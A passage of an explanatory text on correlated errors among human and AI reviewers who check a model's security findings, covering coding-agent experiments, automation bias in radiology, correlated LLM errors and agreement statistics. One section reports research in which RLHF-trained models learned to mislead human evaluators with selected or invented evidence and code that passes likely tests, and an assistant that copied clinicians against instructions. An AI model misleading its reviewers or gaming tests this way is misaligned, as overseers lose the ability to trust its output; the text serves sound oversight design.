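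### The experiment repeated with coding agents

AI coding agents make it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million more tests. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

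A single bad program makes that gap look smaller than the tenfold one in the original experiment. It failed 10,469 tests, more than all the others combined, so its failures would often have coincided with another program's by chance. Without it, independent programs would produce only about 30 joint failures, while at least 419 of the observed ones would remain.

Most of the agents' failures came from one mistake. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger. Using a different agent or language often made no difference. In 121 pairs, both programs failed exactly the same tests, and 87 of those pairs combined programs from different agent systems.

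Majority voting among three programs reduced the mean number of failures from about 387 to 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program. Without that program, the mean for single programs would have been about 173. Voting can't help on a test where two of the three programs make the same mistake, and the worst groups of three failed 419 tests. But 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs.

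A broader study by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern. It tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figure was below 30%. With five programs, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt.

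In these experiments, people and models wrote programs, which is a different task from judging a finding. In the railway data, which are closer to that task, people who worked in the same way also tended to miss the same faults.

### When a few false findings deceive everyone

A few very convincing false findings can change how many checks are needed. In the 70/90/20 example, three unanimous confirmations were enough to pass a 99% threshold.

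Now suppose that every reviewer wrongly confirms the same 15 of the 300 false findings, or 5%, and that errors on true findings are still independent. To keep the overall rate of wrongly confirming false findings at 20%, each reviewer must confirm about 15.8% of the other 285. A team that tested its reviewers one at a time would see no difference from the original example.

| Unanimous confirmations | True findings left | False findings left | Share of remaining false findings that the latest reviewer confirmed | Probability of being true | Probability if errors were independent |
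|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 630 | 60.0 | 20% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Two | 567 | 22.1 | 37% | 96.2% | 97.9% |
| Three | 510 | 16.1 | 73% | 96.9% | 99.5% |
| Four | 459 | 15.2 | 94% | 96.8% | 99.9% |

The probability that a confirmed finding is true never reaches 99%, and the fourth confirmation slightly lowers it. Each reviewer removes most of the ordinary false findings but none of the 15 deceptive ones, so only about one ordinary false finding remains alongside those 15 when the fourth reviewer starts. The fourth reviewer therefore confirms 94% of the remaining false findings but only 90% of the remaining true ones, which makes that confirmation weak evidence that a finding is false. If 20 reviewers all had to agree, only 85 true findings would survive alongside the 15 deceptive ones, and the probability would fall to 85%.

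A rejection by the fourth reviewer would, strangely, raise the probability to 98.2%, because no reviewer rejects a deceptive finding. No team should rely on this result, since it holds only if deceptive findings fool every reviewer, but it shows how little a fourth check of the same kind can add.

Even five deceptive findings among the 300 false ones would keep the probability below the 99% threshold. It would peak at about 98.9%, after four confirmations. A team would need a large set of planted errors to notice a group that small.

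Changing the method works better than adding reviewers. Suppose two engineers read the code and confirm the finding, and a third then tries the attack on a copy of the site. This trial is as accurate as a reader, confirming 90% of true findings and 20% of false ones. But its mistakes are unrelated to the readers', so it confirms only 20% of the false findings that every reader would confirm. About 510 true findings and 4.4 false ones pass all three checks, which raises the probability that a passing finding is true to 99.1%.

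### The effective number of reviewers

Reviewers sometimes give ratings instead of votes, such as a score from 0 to 10 for how serious a flaw is, and the team takes the average. Suppose each rating has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation r. The error of the average of n ratings then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The correlated panel is therefore as precise as a smaller independent panel of

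n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

reviewers. Five reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.3 count as about 2.3 independent ones, and ten count as 2.7. However many the team adds, the effective number stays below 1/r, which here is 3.3.

The correlation in this formula is between the reviewers' errors. Their ratings will also correlate because they respond to the same facts, so good reviewers of varied cases will agree closely even if their errors are independent. The team again needs cases with known answers to separate correlated errors from agreement on the facts.

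The formula can be too optimistic for votes. In the reworked example, two reviewers' errors on false findings have a correlation of about 0.21, so the formula counts three reviewers as 2.1 independent ones. But a finding that all three confirm has a 96.9% probability of being true, compared with 97.9% after only two independent confirmations. The average correlation doesn't reflect that the joint errors are concentrated on 15 false findings that no reviewer will ever catch.

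### The beta-factor

Nuclear engineers have a simple way to allow for such cases. A reactor may have several backup pumps, and one cause, such as a flood or a maintenance error, can disable them all. This is a common-cause failure. The beta-factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from causes of this kind. If each pump fails with probability Q, the chance that all n pumps fail is approximately

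βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^n.

Suppose each of three pumps fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion demands. If 10% of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that disables every pump (β = 10%), all three fail together about once in 10,000 demands. A fourth pump would barely change that rate, because the shared cause would disable it too.

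In the reworked example, each reviewer confirms 20% of false findings. Deceptive findings account for 5 of those 20 percentage points, so β is 25%. However many reviewers the team adds, at least 5% of false findings will get past all of them. The team can lower that figure only by changing what the reviewers have in common, such as their method or the evidence they see.

The beta-factor is rough because it assumes that a common cause disables every component. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 551 of the 1,255 joint failures involved only two programs, and none involved more than eight of the 27, so a β estimated from pairs would greatly overstate how often a large panel fails as a whole. A team can get a better estimate by giving several reviewers the same planted false findings and calculating what share of those confirmed by one reviewer are also confirmed by all the others. With three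 reviewers in the reworked example, that share would be about 27%, slightly above the true 25% because a few ordinary false findings also get past all three by chance.

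## Blind spots shared by human reviewers and the model

Reviewers can share a weakness with the model as well as with one another. Every false finding is a case the model has already got wrong, so an engineer who catches most mistaken bug reports may still accept the kind this model writes.

A reviewer can make the same errors as the model for four reasons. The case may be hard for both, the reviewer may see the model's answer before judging, the reviewer may see only evidence that the model selected, or the reviewer may check the finding with the same model or a similar one.

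### Cases that are hard for both

Suppose the pharmacy's image program checks a picture's dimensions in one module and uses them in a distant one. A model that overlooks the check will report a flaw that doesn't exist. An engineer working independently of the model can overlook it too, because the check is in an unlikely place.

Breast screening gives a better idea of how often this happens, because biopsies and later examinations show who had cancer. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 cancers in women whose earlier mammogram had been read as normal by two Australian radiologists. Specialists reviewed the earlier images and judged that the screening radiologists had missed about a quarter of the cancers. Two AI models detected 83% and 80% of those missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of the cancers that the study counted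 as properly detected by screening. The models were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to miss a cancer if people had missed it. They also did worse when two radiologists, who knew that cancer was present, disagreed about where it was.

Even so, the models found about four in five of the cancers that two people had missed. The share is lower for interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* (2025) describes a study in which AI caught about a third of them, and *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports a quarter in an analysis of 115,973 British scans. Some interval cancers probably left no visible sign on the earlier image, so these figures understate how well AI catches visible cancers that human readers miss.

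People and AI also have different weaknesses. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which an AI system and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, while those the radiologists missed had a median size of 21 millimetres. Because the sample included only disagreements, it can't show how often AI and radiologists miss the same cancer.

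Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, suggest that a model trained largely on human medical writing may absorb the habits of thought that mislead clinicians, which could give both the same blind spots. They also warn against assuming that clinicians and models share a blind spot because their errors have the same name. Both "anchor", but a clinician fixates on a first impression, while a model may be reacting to the order of the information in its prompt, so the two may go wrong on different patients.

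### Seeing the model's answer first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgement. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results.

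| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. Sánchez adds that no patient's care depended on the readings and that real systems err much less often than 12 times in 40. The caveat about error rates matters less for AI findings, because 30% of the model's findings in the 70/90/20 example are also false.

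Later studies suggest that experience protects people from some AI errors but not others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated those scans unremarkable 63% of the time without AI, but only 23% of the time with the AI's marks. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both conditions.

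In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms without AI and again with AI six weeks later. The AI had missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms. The readers correctly cleared 39% of the false-alarm cases with AI and 21% without it, so the false alarms did not mislead them. But on the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Because everyone read without AI first, the study can't separate the AI's effect from the effect of rereading the cases, though rereading seems unlikely to have caused such a large fall.

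One explanation is that an expert can check a false alarm and dismiss it, but has nothing specific to check when the model reports nothing. If so, the pharmacy's senior engineers may be fairly good at rejecting a false report that cites a particular line of code. They would be more likely to be misled when the model reports nothing about a faulty file.

Written advice can mislead even people who have learned about its weaknesses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and they could choose whether to consult the AI's recommendations. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their diagnoses were 73% accurate, compared with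 85% for the other group, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the whole loss fell on the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

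Wrong advice may mislead reviewers even when it doesn't come from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. At the pharmacy, an engineer who can see two colleagues' signatures on the form has also seen an answer before judging.

### Evidence that the model selected

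A reviewer who never sees the model's verdict can still depend on the model for evidence. A report of the image flaw might quote ten lines of code accurately but omit the check that makes them harmless. An engineer who reads only those lines and reasons correctly will reach the same wrong conclusion as the model.

Training can make this problem worse. Developers commonly train language models by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect by giving people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by about 18 on programming problems.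 The models learned to defend wrong answers about the text by picking out favourable evidence or inventing it. In programming, they learned to write faulty code that passed the tests people were likely to try.

Newer evidence supports part of this account. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a diagnostic assistant and instructed it to analyse each case before considering the clinician's opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, its answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not. They suggest that training on human approval may be the cause, because it rewards agreement, but they did not test this. Their result shows a model adapting to its reviewer, which is different from producing errors that are harder to detect. Wen and colleagues' figures come from hurried reviewers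 and from models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they show that the effect can occur but not how large it is now.

A model's output can also influence a reviewer who has all the evidence. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study could see the whole mammogram, yet their eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second (0.44, down from 0.47) when they read cancers that the AI had failed to mark. This change probably accounts for only part of the fall in sensitivity. Sánchez points out that many explanations of a model's predictions are approximations that software computes afterward, so they may increase a clinician's trust without helping the clinician tell right answers from wrong ones.

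### Checking with a similar model

An engineer who is short of time may ask another AI model whether the report is correct. The reliability of the engineer's signature then depends largely on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models' mistakes overlap, after correcting for chance. According to Ghanem's summary of the results, models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third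 of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared AI and human reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms from those reviews. The AI reviewers used models from three companies: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The GPT-5.2 reviewer scored 60% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, while the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised points that no human had made.

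Together, the AI reviewers added less variety than three human reviewers would have. Overlap was 21.0% between AI reviewers and 3.1% between human ones. Overlapping criticisms can be correct, so these figures don't directly measure shared error. Each AI reviewer was also limited to five criticisms, which may have pushed them towards the same main points. But the scientists identified 16 weaknesses that recurred in the AI reviews and not in the human ones, such as a poor grasp of a subfield's methods, and a second AI reviewer may well have the same weaknesses.

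Zietsman (2026) planted five bugs that broke specialist rules, such as those for an aircraft's fuel reserve, and had four models review each bug five times. All four missed a violation of a medical coding rule in every run. Three also missed the fuel error every time, with Claude asserting that the wrong figures were the official ones, but Gemini caught it in all five runs. Of these two bugs, switching models helped only with the fuel error. Rerunning the same model hardly ever helped, because all five runs gave the same result in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and bug. The five bugs were chosen for their obscurity, so they can't show how common such blind spots are, but they do show that five clean reviews by the same model can provide no more evidence than one.

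### People are trained alike too

Human reviewers may be no better than the model, since they have read the same textbooks and learned the same habits. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, for example, programmers at two universities made the same mistakes.

Ghanem replies that the overlap between this checker's errors and this model's errors is what matters. People and models learn differently and from different material, so he expects a person to share fewer errors with a model than another model would. Part of his evidence is that tiny changes to an image, designed to fool image-recognition software, affect people much less. That is weak evidence that an engineer will see through a well-written but false bug report. Amoei and colleagues cite a more relevant study, in which Zöller and colleagues compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases. Physicians' errors differed from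 models' errors more than different models' errors differed from each other.

The reply is convincing about the first human check but not about the second, because two engineers with similar training still share errors. Suppose a model produces 300 false findings and an engineer, working without seeing its reports, confirms 60 of them (20%). If a second engineer with a similar background confirms 40% of those, 24 false findings pass both checks.

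Suppose instead that an AI checker replaces the first engineer, and that it shares many of the model's errors and confirms half of the 300. If the remaining engineer's errors are unrelated to the checker's, 30 false findings get through. So two engineers with similar training can still do slightly better than one engineer and an AI checker similar to the model, though the AI check would cost much less. Different rates could reverse the order, so the organisation has to measure how much the checkers' errors overlap.

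### Judging before seeing the answer

The most direct protection against automation bias is to have reviewers record a verdict before they see the model's. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers in China. A third worked without AI as a comparison, and the others received correct AI advice on six classroom problems and misleading advice on six more. When the advice was misleading, trainees who had already recorded an answer had 1.9 times the odds of ending up right, compared with those who had seen the advice first, and 60% lower odds of copying the advice in full.

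Judging first might also make people stick to their own mistakes when the advice is right. The trainees who judged first had 18% lower odds of a correct answer in that situation. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 13% higher, so a real drop in accuracy remains possible.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements. In both, participants made more accurate judgements when they recorded them before seeing wrong AI advice than when they made them afterwards. When the advice was right, seeing it before judging seemed to help in one experiment, but the difference was not significant in the other, which was larger.

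Everett and colleagues' trial gives a reason for clinicians to consult the AI before forming their own judgment, at least when the model is better than they are. Seventy American clinicians worked through written cases. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85%, those who consulted it after answering scored 82%, and those without it scored 75%. The overall difference between the two AI groups was not significant, but those who used it from the start scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone did at least as well as either group that used it.

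That trial measured the quality of the joint answer, but a check needs a second source of evidence, and the clinician's first answer provides one only if the organisation keeps it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography participants could change their answers after seeing the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or by 9.6 among students. The pharmacy's form should therefore record each engineer's first verdict as well as the final one. The team should also keep the engineers' notes out of the model's prompt until it has answered, because Everett and colleagues' assistant copied clinicians despite instructions to work independently.

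### Raw evidence and planted errors

Hiding the model's answer from reviewers is harder when their task is to check a finding. An engineer who receives one file and the question "Is there a flaw here?" will guess that the model found one. Mixing in files in which the model found nothing removes the hint and also tests for flaws the model missed.

Engineers also need access to evidence beyond what the model selected. At the pharmacy, that means the full source code, the build configuration and a copy of the site to test. Searching all of it without guidance could take days. A compromise is to tell the engineer which function is suspect but withhold the model's argument until the engineer has recorded a verdict. This speeds up the work, but the model's output still determines where the engineer starts looking.

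This remedy has less direct support than judging first. In one of Zietsman's experiments, comments in the code happened to state the rules that the code broke, so the reviewing model could compare the two. After Zietsman replaced the comments with neutral descriptions, the model missed one of the five bugs in every run. Tests based on the specialist rules caught all five. But Zietsman wrote the tests knowing where the bugs were, and the reviewers were models, so the experiment shows only that outside evidence can reveal an error that the code does not.

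A team can measure automation bias among its own reviewers by planting false findings in their real work. The best source is the model's own past false findings, because errors that a colleague invents may be less persuasive. Suppose engineers review 200 of these, 100 with the model's report and 100 without it. If they confirm 35 of the findings with reports and 20 of those without, the reports have added 15 percentage points to the false acceptance rate. The team has to withdraw planted findings before anyone acts on them.

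Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts stopped checking automation that was reliably right, and became vigilant again when its reliability varied. Telling people about errors may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested 175 students, who classified tissue samples from an invented disease, and found that a warning reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted. But the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI's limitations and still followed bad advice, so a warning is a poor substitute for hiding the AI's answer.

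### An audit of paired errors

Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital measure the overlap on its own cases before adopting a model. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both sets of answers against a standard chosen in advance. Their worked example uses 1,000 cases.

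| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about seven cases. They are both wrong on 15, which gives a coincident-failure ratio of 2.1.

The model is still right on 80 of the clinicians' 95 errors, only about eight fewer than if their errors were independent. Whether that difference matters depends on how sure a hospital must be before it acts. When the clinician and the model agree, they are right at least 98.3% of the time (845 out of 860), compared with 99.2% if their errors were independent. A hospital with a 99% threshold would therefore wrongly act on agreement if it assumed independence. The true figure is above 98.3% if the clinician and the model gave different wrong diagnoses in some of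 the 15 cases where both erred, because those cases would count as disagreements. The audit should therefore record each diagnosis as well as whether it was right.

Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the ratio exceeds a limit such as 1.2, with a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. They would send disagreements to a second clinician who judges independently, which in the example means at least 140 cases in 1,000. Clinicians should then repeat the audit while using the model, because errors that did not overlap in the first audit may overlap once clinicians see the model's answers. A new version of the model requires another audit, since it can be more accurate overall and still fail more often on the cases that clinicians get wrong.

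They know of no hospital that has published such a table, so the method is still a proposal. The main practical difficulty is sample size. If a clinician and a model with the error rates in the example erred independently, an audit of 1,000 cases would have only a 3% chance of showing that the ratio is below 1.2, and 20,000 cases would raise the chance only to 60%. Heavy overlap is easier to detect, since the 15 shared errors in the example put the whole 95% confidence interval above the limit. A pharmacy's technical team could therefore learn from a modest audit that its engineers share too many of a model's errors, but it would need far more cases to show that they don't.

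## Measuring agreement between reviewers

To measure how often reviewers make mistakes on the same cases, a team needs cases with known answers, and most teams have few. They usually do have several reviewers' verdicts on the same findings, which are enough to calculate inter-rater reliability, a measure of how consistently different reviewers judge the same cases. However, inter-rater reliability can be high even when the reviewers are wrong.

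### Working out kappa by hand

Suppose two of the pharmacy's engineers separately judge the same 100 findings.

| | Second engineer confirms | Second engineer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First engineer confirms** | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| **First engineer rejects** | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of findings on which both give the same verdict, which here is 94%. But each engineer confirms 95 findings in 100, so they would agree most of the time even if they signed at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

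κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the share of findings the engineers would agree on if each confirmed the same number but chose them at random. Both would then confirm 0.95 × 0.95 of the findings and both would reject 0.05 × 0.05, which adds up to 0.905. So kappa is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

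Kappa is low because of the rejections. When one engineer rejects a finding, the other rejects it only two times in five.

Many papers describe kappa values using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.37 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary.

### The dispute over rare verdicts

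If the engineers had agreed on 94% of findings but confirmed only half of them, kappa would be 0.88. Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, which some statisticians consider a defect, and this can produce odd results. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests a system for extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two sets of ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed about all 14 models. When every rating is the same, the formula divides zero by zero, so the reported 0.00 is only a convention.

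*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes a dispute over kappa. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as if reviewers had assigned every rating at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues disagree, arguing that no measure can easily show high reliability when the cases are nearly all alike.

AC1, Gwet's alternative to kappa, assumes much less chance agreement when one verdict dominates. With the formula in *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, chance agreement in the engineers' table is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095, and AC1 is 0.93. Another measure, G, is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, which is 0.88 here. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared such measures on a million two-by-two tables and favoured G and AC1 over kappa. However, a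 team can't compare an AC1 of 0.93 with someone else's kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1.

There is a good argument for using kappa to decide how much a check is worth. If two engineers each sign 95 forms in 100 at random, without reading the findings, their expected kappa is 0 but their expected AC1 is about 0.90. Only kappa shows that their signatures are worthless. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found something similar when three AI models graded answers about medical treatment. In one category, the models agreed on a high percentage of answers, but low kappas showed that the agreement resulted from very unbalanced data.

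But good reviewers can also have a low kappa when nearly all the findings they check are true. Suppose 98% of a model's findings are true, and two reviewers with independent errors each confirm 97% of true findings and 5% of false ones. They would produce almost exactly the engineers' table, with a kappa of 0.36. If half of the findings were true, the same two reviewers would have a kappa of 0.85.

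Kappa is also unstable when rejections are rare. If each engineer had confirmed a different one of the two findings they both rejected, kappa would fall from 0.37 to −0.04. If each had instead rejected one more of the findings that only the other rejected, it would rise to 0.65. A team should therefore publish the whole table and plant enough false findings in the set that reviewers have some to reject.

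### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa needs two reviewers who both judge every case. In practice, engineers on a rota each see a different part of the queue. Krippendorff's alpha allows for any number of reviewers and for missing verdicts:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

Expected disagreement is how often two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. The engineers gave 190 confirmations and 10 rejections, so expected disagreement is 2 × 190 × 10/(200 × 199), or 0.0955. They actually disagreed on 6% of findings, which gives an alpha of about 0.37, the same as kappa. Alpha also shares kappa's problem with rare verdicts. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for redacting text, calculated alpha separately for text that reviewers nearly always redact and text they nearly always leave alone. Alpha was misleadingly low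 for both.

Some categories have an order, such as CISA's responses from "Track" to "Act". A weighted kappa counts a disagreement between neighbouring categories as less serious than one between the extremes, and alpha can do the same. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, raters scoring how accessible each model was never disagreed by more than one step, and the weighted kappa was 0.91.

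For numerical scores, such as severity from 0 to 10, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases, rather than from differences between reviewers or random error. An ICC of 0.75 means that 75% of the variation comes from real differences between the cases.

The ICC has several versions, and the choice can matter. Suppose one engineer scores three flaws 2, 4 and 6, and another scores them 4, 6 and 8. They rank the flaws identically, so the consistency ICC is 1. But the second engineer always scores two points higher, so the absolute-agreement ICC is only 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a gap between them indicates a systematic difference between reviewers. Consistency is enough if a team uses the scores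 only to fix the worst flaws first, but a team that closes the site at any score above 7 needs absolute agreement.

| Measure | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any verdicts in categories | High when one verdict dominates |
| Cohen's kappa | Two reviewers who both judge every case, in categories | Low and unstable when one verdict is rare |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of reviewers, with gaps; categories, ranks or numbers | Low and unstable when one verdict is rare |
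| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Low when the cases are much alike |

The largest recent study of expert reviewers illustrates the last weakness. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders, drawing on a database of 134,991. Reviewers' scores differed least from one another at the Foundation Dam, yet its ICC was the lowest of the four, at 0.18. The foundation's applications all received similar scores, so even small disagreements between reviewers were large compared with the differences between applications.

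### How many ratings to average

Averaging several reviewers' scores cancels out some of their individual errors. If a single rating has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Solving for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a chosen reliability R:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)).

Suppose the pharmacy's severity scores have a single-rater ICC of 0.4. To reach 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability, the team needs 0.75 × 0.6/(0.4 × 0.25) = 4.5 raters, which rounds up to five. To reach 0.9, it needs 14 raters.

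At the Norwegian funders, single reviews had ICCs between 0.18 and 0.29, so Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. The funders averaged between 3.5 and 4.7 reviewers and reached reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* cites a simulation by the US National Institutes of Health in which four reviewers was the ideal number, and a study at McGill University that used 11.

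The number of raters a team calculates it needs depends on which cases it uses to measure reliability (r). In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) had 605 experienced reviewers score summaries of invented proposals. For a proposal with no weaknesses, 55% of reviewers chose the same overall score. For one with a risky method and a risky investigator, only 29% chose the most common score. A team that measures reliability on easy findings will therefore underestimate how many raters contested findings need.

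The average of enough raters' scores is reliable almost regardless of how good each rater is. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people rated the accuracy of information with a single-rater ICC of 0.31, but the reliability of their average was 0.99. Another 265 similar people would therefore give nearly the same average. This doesn't show that the average is right, because the formula counts errors shared by all the raters as information about the case. The effective number of reviewers is the better guide to accuracy because it accounts for correlated errors.

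### How many raters AI evaluation needs

AI developers face a related question when they use human ratings to compare two models. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) report on simulations at Google based on real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety and similar subjects. They found that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few for a reliable comparison, which often takes more than ten.

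The best way to divide a budget between items and raters depends on the measure. More items generally help more than extra raters if developers only want to know how often a model matches the majority opinion, but capturing the range of opinion requires more raters on each item. Korn and Welty say that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough with the right balance.

Earlier work by the same group gave a much larger number. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated one model that matched human ratings and another with small distortions, then tested whether the ratings were enough to distinguish them. When they compared the models by average error size, even a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total. The two results probably differ partly because of how far apart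 the compared models were, since a small difference takes more data to detect.

Both figures may be too low, because those simulations treated the ratings of each item as independent of the ratings of other items. But one person rates many items and brings the same habits to each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this, and the best number of raters per item, measured by average error, rose from 40 to 100 for a set of chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for a set of social media comments. On most measures, the comments needed two to five times as many ratings in total.

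People can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is offensive, so the spread of their opinions is part of what developers want to measure. A program either has a flaw or doesn't, so a bug report doesn't necessarily need ten engineers to read it. The number of checks it needs depends on how reviewers err and how confident people must be before acting.

The trade-off between more items and more raters per item does apply when a team studies its own reviewers. Suppose the team can collect 1,000 verdicts from reviewers like those in the 70/90/20 example, and wants to estimate what share of the model's findings a typical reviewer confirms. One verdict on each of 1,000 findings gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, while five verdicts on each of 200 findings give about 2.5. But the team can't measure how often reviewers disagree from single verdicts, so it should have at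 least two people judge some of the findings.

### How a shared mistake raises agreement

In the 70/90/20 example, each reviewer confirms 630 of 700 true findings and 60 of 300 false ones. The table compares two pairs of such reviewers. The reviewers in one pair make all their errors independently of each other, while those in the other pair both confirm the same 60 false findings.

| | Independent errors | Same 60 false findings fool both |
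|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 78% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| False findings that both confirm | 12 | 60 |
| Share of jointly confirmed findings that are true | 97.9% | 90.4% |

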